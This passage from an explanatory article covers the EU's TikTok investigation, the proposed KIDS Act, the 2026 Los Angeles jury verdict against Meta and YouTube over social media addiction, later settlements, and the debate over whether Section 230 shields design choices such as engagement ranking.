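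A TikTok spokesperson said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The same limit applies to Meta. At the third-quarter 2026 rate, 6% of Meta's annual advertising revenue would be about $15 billion.

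In September 2026, the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply by adding a survey signal with very little weight, unless the final law sets a minimum weight.

### The Los Angeles verdict

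In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child, which had worsened her mental health problems. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

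Meta earns the amount of the award, $6 million, from advertising in about 13 minutes. The verdict matters more than the award because it could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, and a thousand such awards would total $6 billion.

Both companies asked for a new trial, but Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June, and they filed notices of appeal in July. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) quotes Meta's response to the verdict, that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Experiments can't settle what caused one person's illness, and the jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor. Its verdict therefore doesn't show how often feeds harm people.

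Later cases ended in settlements rather than verdicts. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement in Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion, and Meta must also make many changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta also settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles test trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

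### The free-speech objection

Section 230 of a 1996 US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Los Angeles plaintiff avoided it by suing over design features such as autoplay, and the trial judge accepted that the claims concerned product design, not speech. A New Mexico court took a similar approach in a case over child exploitation on Meta's platforms. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, the jury in that case ordered Meta to pay $375 million.

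Mike Masnick rejects the distinction between design and content in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He imagines an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. It would have the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but nobody would become addicted to it, so he concludes that any harm must come from the content. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, regards a platform's choices about presenting posts as a publisher's editorial decisions. Masnick fears that courts could apply the design theory to any website, because even a small forum must order its posts.

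The thought experiment shows that design can't harm people without content, but design could still make a difference. To test whether it does, researchers have to keep the available content the same and change the ranking. Milli and colleagues came close to this and found that Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier tweets than chronological order did. Likewise, in the Commission's case against TikTok, each video may be harmless, and no single author decides that a teenager will see hundreds of them in a row.

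This evidence doesn't refute the legal objection, because a newspaper editor who fills the front page with angry stories also changes what readers see, and US law protects that choice. With a ranking model, by contrast, nobody at the company chose the particular sequence or can say why a given teenager received it. But the company did choose to maximise engagement, and a court could treat that choice as either an editorial policy or a product flaw.
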